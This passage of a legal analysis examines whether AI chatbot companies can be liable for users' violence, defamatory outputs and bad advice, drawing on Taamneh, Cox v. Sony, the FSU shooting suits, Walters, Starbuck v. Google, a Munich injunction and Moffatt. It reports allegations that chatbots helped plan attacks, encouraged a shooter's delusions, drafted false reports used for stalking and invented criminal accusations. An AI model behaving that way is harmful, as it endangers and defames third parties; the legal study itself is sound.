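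Justice Elena Kagan, again for a unanimous Court, held that Mexico had alleged only that the gun makers were indifferent to illegal sales, not that they helped with them. To aid a crime, a person must take part in it as something he "wishes to bring about". Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers assisted, and the makers sold to independent distributors, not to dealers. Kagan contrasted the case with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company kept mailing a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed and offered him discounts for buying in bulk. That company was encouraging a particular customer whose orders made sense only as part of a crime.

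In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), record companies sued Cox over customers who shared music illegally through its internet service. The companies had sent Cox more than 160,000 notices about the accounts responsible, and Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement in about two years. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court held that a provider is not liable for its customers' copyright infringement merely because it knows about the infringement and continues to serve them. The provider must have intended the infringement, which a plaintiff can show only by proving that the provider induced it or supplied a service tailored to it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had needlessly ruled out ordinary aiding-and-abetting principles.

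Of these defendants, Cox most resembles a chatbot company that keeps serving a user it has reason to distrust, because the notices identified particular accounts. The companies in *Taamneh* knew only that ISIS was somewhere among their users.

### What a state court can take from these cases

None of the three decisions binds a judge applying state tort law. *Taamneh* interpreted a terrorism statute, *Smith & Wesson* used the federal criminal standard, and *Cox* is copyright law. *Taamneh* will carry the most weight because Thomas built it from ordinary tort cases, especially *Halberstam*. But Mentzer (2025) points out in *Reading Minds*, a *Columbia Law Review* note, that the Court ultimately decided the case on the principle that people are not usually liable for inaction. Thomas's discussion of knowledge therefore matters less in a case about active help, and a chatbot plaintiff will describe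 a reply as active help.

California's rule is stricter than *Halberstam* in one respect and possibly looser than *Taamneh* in another. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court required actual knowledge of the specific wrong, so a general suspicion about a customer is not enough. The court also said that ordinary banking transactions can be substantial assistance if the bank knows they are helping the customer commit that wrong. An earlier California appeals decision, *Howard v. Superior Court* (1992), required a conscious decision to take part for the purpose of helping. The Tumbler Ridge judge may have to choose between the two if she applies California law. Neither helps a plaintiff whose only complaint is that the company knew and did nothing, because California courts do not treat failing to prevent a tort as aiding it.

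The law is less settled in Florida, where courts have mostly recognised aiding-and-abetting claims over fraud and breaches of trust. A plaintiff would have to persuade a judge to extend them to a shooting.

The word "encouragement" in section 876(b) could matter more for chatbots than it has for other services. The terrorism statute in *Taamneh* mentions only assistance. The Restatement's commentary treats encouragement as moral support, which can make an adviser as responsible as someone who physically helped, if the adviser knows the act is wrongful. If a chatbot gave a user no useful information but kept agreeing that his victim deserved to be harmed, it might fall under section 876(b) in a state that follows it, but not under the terrorism statute.

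Section 876(c) is a related rule that does not require knowledge. It applies to a defendant who gives substantial assistance and whose own conduct, considered separately, breaches a duty to the victim. A plaintiff who relies on it must still prove that the defendant owed a duty to strangers.

### Does writing the help make a difference?

Twitter, Smith & Wesson and Cox each supplied much the same thing to everyone, whereas a chatbot writes for one person in response to what that person has just said. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman's suit against OpenAI in California. She alleges that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to create false clinical-style reports that presented her as abusive and dangerous, and that he sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. If so, ChatGPT wrote the harmful documents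 rather than merely transmitting them. She also says he could not otherwise have produced such convincing papers so quickly or in such volume, which is a very direct allegation of substantial assistance.

A human ghostwriter who knew what the reports were for would almost certainly be liable. OpenAI could argue that its model handles every prompt by the same process, much as the algorithms in *Taamneh* handled every post. That argument seems weak to the extent that liability depends on how much help the user got, because the model writes new text, whereas those algorithms only sorted existing posts.

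OpenAI's stronger argument is about state of mind. A tailored reply shows that the system took the user's request into account, but it doesn't show that anyone at the company joined in the user's wrongdoing. If OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests and it complied anyway, the reply is a safeguard failure, nearly the opposite of something the company wished to bring about. Under *Taamneh*'s sliding scale, very substantial help may reduce how much knowledge a plaintiff has to show, but a plaintiff with no evidence of knowledge still loses.

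*How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities Applies*, an article in the *University of Chicago Legal Forum*, notes that social media companies can often avoid these questions by relying on Section 230. A chatbot company probably can't rely on it for replies its own model composed, so the knowledge requirement may be its main defence against an aiding claim.

### Whose knowledge is the company's?

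Under ordinary agency law, what an employee learns counts as the company's knowledge if it matters to that employee's job, even if the employee's superiors never hear about it. A human reviewer who reads an account to judge whether the user is dangerous is therefore the plaintiff's best witness to what the company knew.

Senior managers at AI companies know that, among hundreds of millions of users, some are planning violence. The companies in *Taamneh* had the same kind of knowledge, which is too general to support a claim over one attack.

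Sometimes each employee knows only part of the relevant facts. One may have read a threat, while another knows that the same person has opened a new account. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different bank employees knew. Another appeals court rejected that approach in *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010), a fraud case, because combining innocent pieces of knowledge can attribute to a company a guilty state of mind that no employee had. The later decision looks like the better guide because aiding and abetting is a deliberate wrong.

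An automated flag is harder to classify. The third Restatement of Agency treats a computer program as a tool, not an agent, so a company does not automatically know what its software registers. The 38 flags that Google's systems allegedly attached to Jonathan Gavalas's account are good evidence that Google *could* have known about his state. That may be enough for negligence, but a plaintiff needs more to prove aiding and abetting.

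Wilful blindness might supply the knowledge that aiding and abetting requires. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a defendant counts as knowing a fact if it believes the fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. A company that sent its most serious flags to a queue and told staff not to open it would be at risk under this test. One that read as many flags as it could and missed some would be careless at most. However, most flags for rare dangers are wrong, so a typical flag does not make the danger highly probable.

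That leaves **words in the conversation that no person read**. A plaintiff can argue that if a call-centre worker had heard the user describe his plan, the company would have known about it, and that a company should not be able to avoid knowing what its customers tell it by replacing the worker with software. The argument has force as policy but little support in existing law, which ties knowledge to a mind. California's AB 316 does not help the plaintiff either, because a company that denies knowledge is arguing that the plaintiff has not proved an element of the claim, not blaming the model.

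In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when a program acts. Two trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the losing side argued that the other must have known the price was a mistake. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. That approach suits a program that always does the same thing with the same input, but a language model's developers can't foresee its replies in that way, and when they trained it they knew nothing about the user in question. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable person would have thought on learning of the trades. His test would help plaintiffs in chatbot cases more.

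### Three conversations

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when a shopping centre is busiest, gives no reason, and attacks someone there a week later. The plaintiff's strongest point is that the user relied on the answer, which the log may prove. But shoppers and shopkeepers ask the same question, and no one reading the exchange would suspect a crime, so the claim should fail on knowledge. It should probably fail on substantial assistance too, because the answer is on the centre's website and helped the attacker no more than a bus timetable would have.

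The plaintiff's case is a little stronger if the user asked many such questions. Linda Hamilton's letters and accounts were individually innocent, but the *Halberstam* court judged them by the enterprise they served. Hamilton saw that whole enterprise, however, so a pattern spread over months of chats helps the plaintiff only if someone at the company saw it.

Suppose a user writes that he means to hurt a former partner who has moved away and asks for help finding out where she lives, and the chatbot works through the problem with him. The assistance is the strongest part of the plaintiff's claim, because it is specific, fits a stated plan against a named person, and may have made the attack possible. Unlike Mexico, this plaintiff can point to the exact wrong that the defendant's product helped with. The reply also shows that the chatbot helped despite the user's stated purpose.

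If no reviewer saw the exchange before the attack, the plaintiff cannot show that a person at the company knew about it. She has to persuade a court to treat the conversation itself as the company's knowledge, or to find wilful blindness. *Rice v. Paladin* does not help her much, because the publisher there had conceded that it meant to assist criminals. She would do better to sue for negligence and argue that the chatbot's replies increased the danger, as the radio station's broadcasts did in *Weirum*, because a jury could then consider what the company should have prevented.

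In a third case, staff have reviewed a user's account and concluded that he is planning an attack. They leave the account open, and the chatbot keeps answering him. Knowledge is now the strongest element of the claim, and the reviewers' notes will prove it, but how strong it is depends on how sure they were. A reviewer who thought there was a one-in-five chance that the user was serious only suspected a plan, and *Casey* requires knowledge.

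Assistance is now the weak point in the plaintiff's claim. If the user spent the following weeks asking for recipes and homework help, the company served a dangerous person without helping him do anything dangerous, and *Taamneh* and *Cox* both favour the company. If he asked for more help with the attack and got it, the plaintiff has both knowledge and assistance at the same time, which makes this the best aiding claim a victim of a chatbot user is likely to have.

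The timing is a problem for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs. Before its review, OpenAI did not have the knowledge that aiding and abetting requires, and the help ChatGPT gave the shooter after the ban went to a second account that OpenAI says it had not recognised as hers. The plaintiffs need evidence that an employee connected the two accounts, or that OpenAI deliberately avoided connecting them.

### The Florida State University suit

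On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee and wounded several others. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). His murder trial was due to begin in October 2026.

The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the people killed, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May 2026. Her complaint cites more than 16,000 interactions with ChatGPT over about eighteen months, some of them about weapons and causing casualties on campus (FOX 35 Orlando, *ChatGPT lawsuit*). She alleges that ChatGPT helped with the logistics of the attack and "inflamed and encouraged" Ikner's delusions (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says ChatGPT gave Ikner publicly available information (KSL, *Lawsuit blames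 ChatGPT maker OpenAI for helping plan a school shooting*).

The widow's complaint resembles an aiding-and-abetting claim, but according to FOX 35 Orlando, she is suing OpenAI only for negligence, and Ikner for battery and wrongful death. That choice makes sense if no OpenAI employee read the chats before the shooting. She has to show only that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger, though she must also show that it owed a duty of care. In its September motion to dismiss, OpenAI disputes both foreseeability and duty. In her reply, the widow also disputes any First Amendment defence. The judge had apparently not ruled by early December.

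The public availability of the information would matter in either kind of claim. It weakens the allegation of substantial help, since Ikner could have looked the facts up. That defense is weaker if ChatGPT assembled the facts for him after he had made his purpose plain, because a person who gathers and arranges public facts for someone they know is planning an attack is still helping. The reported facts do not establish whether he had made it plain, and FOX 35 Orlando notes that nobody knows how much the replies influenced him, if at all. Reading the complete logs in order should show which of the first two conversations above his resembled.

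Reese Gourley, a student whom the gunman shot, filed another federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies. Gourley is seeking punitive damages as well as compensation, according to Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

### Florida's two cases against OpenAI

In a civil suit filed on June 1, 2026, Florida accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters, including the one at Florida State (NPR, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). Most of the suit is about marketing. The Florida Attorney General's Office says that OpenAI and Sam Altman promoted ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. In September a federal judge sent the suit back to state court, finding no federal jurisdiction over the state's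 consumer protection claims (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

Later that month the attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). An aiding claim concerns a particular past crime, so it gives little support to an order that broad, which would have to rest on the deception claims.

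Separately, Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, after prosecutors read Ikner's chat logs. Claims Journal (2026) quotes the company as saying it trains its models to refuse requests that could "meaningfully enable violence". Uthmeier had apparently brought no charges by early December.

Florida punishes a person who aids or counsels a crime as if that person had committed it, but criminal liability is harder to prove than civil liability. A civil plaintiff must show that the defendant more likely than not gave knowing, substantial help. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and Florida's standard jury instruction requires the helper to have had a "conscious intent" that the crime be done. A company might be liable in tort if a reviewer knew about a plan and did nothing, but that reviewer would not have intended a murder. The criminal charge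 would be even harder to prove if no employee had seen the messages, because a corporation's intent has to come from somebody who works there.

Prosecutors could try manslaughter by culpable negligence, which doesn't require intent to kill. They would have to show that the company acted with reckless disregard for human life, which is far worse than ordinary carelessness, and that its conduct, not only Ikner's, caused the deaths. Florida would be testing this theory alone. The Center for Assurance Research and Engineering at George Mason University calls the state's approach to chatbot companies "particularly aggressive" and leaves open whether others will follow.

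### Why the claim against Google survived

The best-known aiding claim to survive a motion to dismiss in a chatbot case is from *Garcia*, a suicide case. The plaintiff alleged that Google helped Character Technologies sell the public a defective product, so the claim did not involve helping a user.

Judge Conway, of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, found that Garcia had plausibly alleged both knowledge and assistance. Google had allegedly refused in 2021, on safety grounds, to release the founders' earlier model, which gave it reason to know what their startup was selling. The alleged assistance was cloud computing, without which the startup could not have run its models for millions of users. Brittain reported in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* that the judge refused Google's request to rule out aiding liability. Google's spokesperson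 replied that the two companies were "entirely separate".

The claim against Google avoided most of the obstacles that victims of a user face. Google was dealing with one business it knew well rather than millions of strangers, and the people who allegedly knew of the technology's faults had evaluated it. The claim still had weaknesses. Knowing in 2021 that one model had faults does not mean knowing two years later that a different company's app was defective, and selling cloud computing is as ordinary a service as Cox's internet connections. A jury might have accepted Google's account, but the case settled before a jury could decide.

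Under this reasoning, cloud providers and investors that know nothing about a customer's model face little risk of liability, unlike those that examined the model, found it dangerous and supplied it anyway. Microsoft, which the Connecticut heirs have sued together with OpenAI, could face an aiding claim of this kind if its own staff knew of a defect in the model before its release.

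## Who answers for a model's false statements?

If a chatbot falsely calls someone a criminal, that person doesn't have to show that the company helped another wrongdoer, because the false statement is itself the injury. Section 230 probably doesn't protect the company if its model made up the accusation. But judges developed defamation law for people who write and print things, and it is harder to apply when no employee wrote or saw the statement. Bad advice to a user, like the advice the Florida pastor says he received, falls under separate rules, which have mostly favoured publishers.

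### The elements of defamation

A plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact that would harm the plaintiff's reputation, that someone else received it, that the defendant was at fault, and that damage followed.

Whether a sentence states a fact depends on how a reasonable reader would understand it. A company can argue that no reasonable person would take a chatbot's statements as fact, but that is an awkward argument for a company whose business is providing answers. The law professor Eugene Volokh replies, in an article on AI libel, that newspaper readers also know that papers make mistakes, yet the law lets them treat each story as factual. John Goldberg, who reviewed the article for the online journal Jotwell, agrees.

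The second element, publication, requires only that one person other than the plaintiff receive the statement. But a chatbot may generate a falsehood only once, for a single user. A plaintiff who finds the falsehood by asking the chatbot about himself has shown only that he received it. The company's logs may show whether anyone else did, but he normally can't demand them until his case survives a motion to dismiss.

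The fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan*, public officials, and later public figures, have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Recklessness requires serious doubts about the statement's truth. A private person usually has to prove only negligence. The negligence standard is easier to apply to chatbots, because a jury can ask whether the company built and ran its model carefully. Actual malice depends on someone's state of mind about a particular statement, and normally nobody at the company has thought about the model's sentence.

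Damage can be just as hard to prove. Goldberg gives the example of a job applicant who can show that an employer rejected them because of the falsehood, and who therefore has a strong claim. Someone who only hears from a friend that a certain question produces the falsehood may not know who else has asked that question, and so may recover little even if the company was careless. Businesses can sometimes point to lost customers. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, alleges that customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI Overview wrongly reported that the state's attorney general was suing it.

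### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI in 2023, apparently the first American case of this kind. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and its output falsely described the complaint as accusing Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

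The judge held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the reply as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link he gave it and had "repeatedly warned" him that it makes factual errors, MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) reported. He also had the actual complaint, and he soon found that the summary was wrong.

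Cason found neither actual malice nor negligence. Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault for releasing a model that it knew would sometimes invent things. She replied that this standard would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence. Walters also had no damages to recover. He admitted that he had lost nothing, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can claim punitive damages.

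The facts strongly favored OpenAI because the only known reader was a journalist who checked the accusation. An employer who had read the same accusation about an applicant and rejected them without checking would have been a much more damaging witness. Cason's reasoning about fault applies more widely. Even Volokh, who thinks AI companies can be liable for libel, accepts that merely knowing a model makes errors is unlikely to amount to actual malice.

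### How a complaint supplies knowledge

A victim can strengthen the case that the company is at fault by telling it about the false statement, as Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. Suppose a man writes to the company that its chatbot is reporting a federal conviction he doesn't have and quoting articles that don't exist. An employee can check this in minutes. If the company then lets the model keep repeating the story, someone there knows it is false or is avoiding finding out. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a finding of actual malice (knowing or reckless falsehood) against a newspaper partly because nobody there had listened to tapes that might have disproved its story.

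Volokh compares the AI company to a bookshop, which doesn't write the books it sells but can be liable if it keeps selling one after learning that it contains a libel.

Robby Starbuck, the conservative activist, says he gave Google this kind of notice. He complained publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024 about falsehoods from Bard, the chatbot Google later merged into Gemini. Google's legal department then received written notices from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025. His suit concerns 22 statements, made between August 14 and October 17, that accused him of crimes including sexual assault and a shooting. Google doesn't contend that they are true.

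In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) asked only whether Starbuck could conceivably win when she denied Google's motion to dismiss in July 2026. That is Delaware's test at this stage, and it is easier to pass than the federal one. Google objected that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the statements. He relied partly on the chatbot, which had allegedly told him that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could not reasonably claim the chatbot habitually made false statements and then rely on this one. Adams accepted the allegation for now because it might be true, and she also relied on two unnamed people who had asked Starbuck about accusations they had read.

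She took the same approach to the chatbot's alleged admission that Google had engineered it to damage the political opponents of Google's executives. These admissions will be poor evidence at trial unless other evidence supports them, because a model can produce an exact figure or a confession without access to any record that would support it.

The notices are a much better basis for actual malice. A plaintiff suing an organisation must prove that the people responsible for the statement had that state of mind, and Google argued that Starbuck had written to its lawyers, not its engineers. Adams answered that managing such a system is a team effort, so the legal department might be among those responsible. Google also complained that Starbuck hadn't disclosed what the notices said. Adams held that the notices might have listed the statements in the suit, and that the court could examine them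 after discovery, the stage when the parties exchange evidence.

Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams pointed out that Cason had ruled on a full record. Delaware also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement. Google had assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so the ruling doesn't decide that question. Starbuck will eventually need clear and convincing evidence of actual malice. The wording of his notices could be decisive, because Google wouldn't learn from a letter about invented sexual assaults that its model would later invent a shooting.

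### Is failing to fix a known falsehood a design fault?

For plaintiffs who need to prove only negligence, Volokh borrows the idea of a reasonable alternative design from product liability law. In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he suggests that a company could make its program check whether a quotation exists, or recheck any accusation of misconduct before displaying it. He also noted that OpenAI's long 2023 technical report on GPT-4 discussed harassment and violent content but never mentioned defamation.

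He also proposes a filter that checks each reply against a list of falsehoods people have reported. Together, the two proposals mean that a company that knows about a falsehood but has no way to stop it has both a culpable state of mind and a badly designed system. He would not make the company investigate an accusation that its model had accurately taken from a credible source. That limit may matter more in future, because Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* reports that the eighth and ninth American AI libel suits in his count allege mischaracterisation rather than invention.

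Filters can block too much or too little. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT wrongly said he had gone to prison for bribery. Blocking a name also hides true information and affects everyone who shares the name. A narrower filter can miss the same accusation in different words, although Volokh would require only reasonable steps.

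Lidsky and Daves's *Inevitable Errors* argues that hallucinations, the false statements that models invent, are unavoidable, and that defamation law should leave "breathing space" for them as it does for some human mistakes. Under their proposal, companies would have to warn users about hallucinations and keep search records for a limited time to help victims prove who saw a falsehood. The law would treat a company that did both as a distributor of information, and users who carelessly spread the falsehood would be liable much as bad journalists are.

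This is a good argument against holding a company liable for the first appearance of a falsehood that nobody could have predicted, but it gives little reason to let the company repeat the falsehood after a complaint. The breathing space that newspapers get has never protected a story the paper knew to be false, and even a distributor can be liable once it knows what it is distributing.

### The Munich injunction

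A German court has gone further than any American court so far in treating a model's words as the company's own. In January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and said the business was known for dubious practices and subscription traps. The model had mixed in information about unrelated companies.

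On May 28, a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), barred Google from repeating most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It held that the overview was Google's own statement because the overview arranged and judged the material in its own words and made a connection found on none of the linked pages. The EU's protections for hosting services therefore did not apply.

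Google argued that users could follow the links and check the overview. The court compared users to people who read only a newspaper's headlines, and said such readers' understanding counts if the headline makes sense on its own. It added that an overview would be of little use if people had to verify it every time. It also reasoned that not holding Google responsible would leave a gap in protection, since the victims couldn't sue the linked websites for statements those sites had never published.

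The court did not decide whether Google must check an overview only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form. It also gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression, since the opinion was generated by an algorithm and reflected nobody's conviction.

The German case differs from *Walters* partly in its remedy. A German court can order someone to stop making a false statement without finding them at fault, and the publishers won no damages. Because of the First Amendment, American judges rarely grant such orders before trial. The German judgment therefore supports the claim that the words are Google's more strongly than the claim that Google owes damages for them.

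Google said it would appeal a German ruling that held it liable, in a case it described as being about "specific and narrow errors" (Reuters, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). In early June, a Berlin court took the opposite view in a different context, treating AI Overviews as another form of search result (The Decoder, *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*). There was apparently no ruling on Google's appeal by early December.

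### When a user relies on bad advice

A person who loses money or gets hurt by acting on false information may sue for negligent misrepresentation. The plaintiff must show that the defendant carelessly supplied the information, that relying on it was reasonable, and that the reliance caused the harm. For purely financial losses, the Restatement (Second) of Torts limits the duty to people the information was meant to guide. California's Supreme Court applied the broader rule for physical injury in *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), where school officials had written glowing references for a man accused of sexual misconduct.

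Publishers usually avoid liability for false statements because they write for the general public. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a case about careless accountants, Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "to an indeterminate class". A New York court had already rejected an investor's claim over a false report on a stock ticker in *Jaillet v. Cashman*. In the mushroom case, *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check its author's facts. A publisher can be liable, however, if it vouches for something. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the magazine company that had given the shoes its seal of approval.

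A chatbot writes each answer for one user, so the person relying on it is not part of an indeterminate class. But nobody at the company has considered that user's question, and a duty to every user who asks about health or money would be enormous.

Companies that use a chatbot to explain their own business have a weaker defence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot said customers could apply for the discount within ninety days of buying a ticket, but its reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and saw no reason why a customer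 should trust one part of the website over another. It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions bind no other court. The conversation took place in November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may have been a much simpler program. The reasoning still fits any deployer that answers questions about its own prices and policies, because the deployer knows the correct answers and customers reasonably assume that it does.

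The Florida pastor's suit against OpenAI, filed in California state court in 2026, is harder. OpenAI has no special knowledge of his health, and it tells users in its terms not to treat replies as a substitute for professional advice. It can argue that someone with serious symptoms should see a doctor regardless of what a chatbot writes. He can respond that OpenAI has encouraged health questions, launching a health feature for ChatGPT in January 2026, but that helps him only if he relied on ChatGPT after the launch or saw similar promotion before it. According to Law360, he alleges that the advice often came with spiritual guidance. That might explain why a pastor trusted the advice, but a jury could also decide that it should have made him doubt it.

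Causation may be easier for him to prove than for the families in the suicide cases. Doctors can often treat a blood clot before it causes a massive embolism, so an expert could estimate how much the delay harmed him. It may be harder to prove that ChatGPT caused the delay.

### What a disclaimer achieves

A disclaimer protects a company least against claims by people the model defames, because they never agreed to the chatbot's terms and a user can't waive a stranger's rights. Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* that a newspaper couldn't accuse a man of child abuse and escape liability by adding that the report might be inaccurate. Labeling the output as fiction might work, but companies are unlikely to want to sell an assistant that way.

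A warning can still affect what a reader reasonably believes. The specific warnings in *Walters*, including that ChatGPT couldn't open the document, probably mattered more than a standing notice at the bottom of the screen would have. Goldberg also expects prominent disclaimers to make judges and juries more sceptical that a falsehood caused any loss. Adams refused to consider Google's notices until there is evidence of what readers of the statements about Starbuck saw.

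Disclaimers are more useful against claims by the user, whose reliance on the advice must be reasonable. A clear statement that the chatbot can't diagnose illness, next to an answer about chest pain, would weaken the pastor's claim far more than a clause in the terms of use. But if the chatbot went on to tell him confidently that he didn't need a doctor, a jury could find that the reassurance cancelled the warning.

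## How is the loss divided among developer, deployer and user?

A company that loses a chatbot suit doesn't always pay for the whole injury, because others, including the user, may share the blame. Dividing the loss is fairly simple in the ChatGPT cases, where the developer and the deployer are the same company. It is harder when a startup builds an app on another company's model.

| Possible defendant | Main route to liability | Main difficulty for the plaintiff |
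|---|---|---|
| Developer | Careless training or testing, or a defective model | Another company chose the audience, instructions and safeguards |
| Deployer | Careless or defective design of the app | It may have no money |
| Component supplier or investor | Supplying a defective part, or helping to build a part into the product | Investing or selling routine services is not enough |
| Executive | Personally directing or approving the careless act | Proof of what that person decided |
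| User | A tort against a third person | The user may be dead, in prison or penniless |

When the user is the injured person, the user isn't a defendant, but their share of the fault can reduce the award.

### Suppliers and investors

Section 5 of the Restatement on products liability makes a component supplier liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and this made the product defective. The first rule covers a company that ships cracked brakes, and the second covers one that ships sound brakes but helps a manufacturer fit them to a lorry that is too heavy for them.

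Google's role in *Garcia* tested both rules. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) reasoned that Google was not a component supplier if, as Garcia alleged, Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and had provided the specialised chips without which the app "wouldn't be a product". Judge Conway found this enough, at that stage, to suggest substantial participation. The alleged defect was that the model's human manner led Sewell to read too much into its words.

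The part about chips is the weakest. Section 5 requires the supplier's participation to make the product defective, and renting out computing power doesn't make a character sound human. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google denied having made "any component part" of the app.

A post on Eric Goldman's blog raises the question of whether the ruling would make any developer strictly liable for every app built on its model. Goldman fears that developers would respond by withholding their models, leaving the market to a few large firms. Section 5 doesn't go that far, since a developer that sells access to a sound model and has no part in designing the app isn't liable under either rule. The hard cases involve traits that are harmless in one app and dangerous in another. A tendency to agree with the user hardly matters in a recipe app but could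 be a serious fault in a companion for lonely teenagers. A court would then have to decide whether the model or the app was defective.

Investing in a company doesn't by itself make someone liable. Shareholders can lose what they put in, but they don't owe the company's debts.

### Founders and executives

A court can set that protection aside if the owners have abused it. Under the Florida test that Judge Conway applied to Character Technologies' founders, the owners must have controlled the company so completely that it had no independent existence, and must have caused the injury by using it fraudulently or for an improper purpose. Garcia alleged that the two founders set up the startup to get around Google's safety rules and later returned to Google, leaving behind "a shell of a company". Conway thought these allegations could conceivably support the theory.

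A plaintiff can avoid that test by showing that an executive took part in the tort. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), the board of a California housing complex ordered a resident to disconnect the outdoor lights she had installed for safety, and an intruder then attacked her. California's Supreme Court let her sue the directors personally. Directors are liable if they authorised or joined in the careless act, or if they knew of a danger under their control and carelessly did nothing.

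The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' allegation that Sam Altman approved the decision not to call the police fits that rule, but an allegation that he ran a company whose model gave a bad answer does not. Companies usually cover their executives' legal costs and damages, so these claims may do more to increase the pressure to settle than to increase the money available to plaintiffs.

### Is a model like an employee?

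Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. Suppose a hospital's chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to stay at home. If the law treated the chatbot as an employee, the hospital would be liable if a nurse would have been careless to give the same advice. The patient would not have to show that the hospital had been careless in choosing or testing the chatbot.

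American law doesn't yet divide the loss among all three, because it treats software as a tool. The closest case is *Mobley v. Workday*, about software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's system and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

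Federal discrimination statutes define an "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Judge Rita Lin held in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that Workday could be such an agent if its customers had delegated rejecting applicants to it. She saw no reason to distinguish a company that does this with software from one that does it with people reading résumés. Otherwise, she noted, if a vendor secretly built a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges and sold it to employers who didn't know, nobody might be liable for intentional discrimination.

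In *Mobley*, Workday is the alleged agent, its customers are the principals (the parties it acts for), and the software is only Workday's way of doing the job. The court has not found anyone liable. Hilbert therefore misreads the case by citing it as one in which a company was liable as the principal. In November 2026 Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to sue as a class and asked Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 applicants with age claims, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026)).

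*Mobley* rests on the wording of statutes, so it doesn't automatically apply to tort law, but its reasoning could persuade a judge that a company that hands a job to software should be responsible for how the software does it. The tribunal in *Moffatt* held Air Canada to much the same standard without calling the chatbot an employee.

### Contracts between the companies

A developer and a deployer can agree in advance who will pay. One may promise to indemnify the other, which means reimbursing it for damages and legal costs. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, advises employers to check the indemnity clauses, audit rights and promises about bias testing in their contracts with AI vendors.

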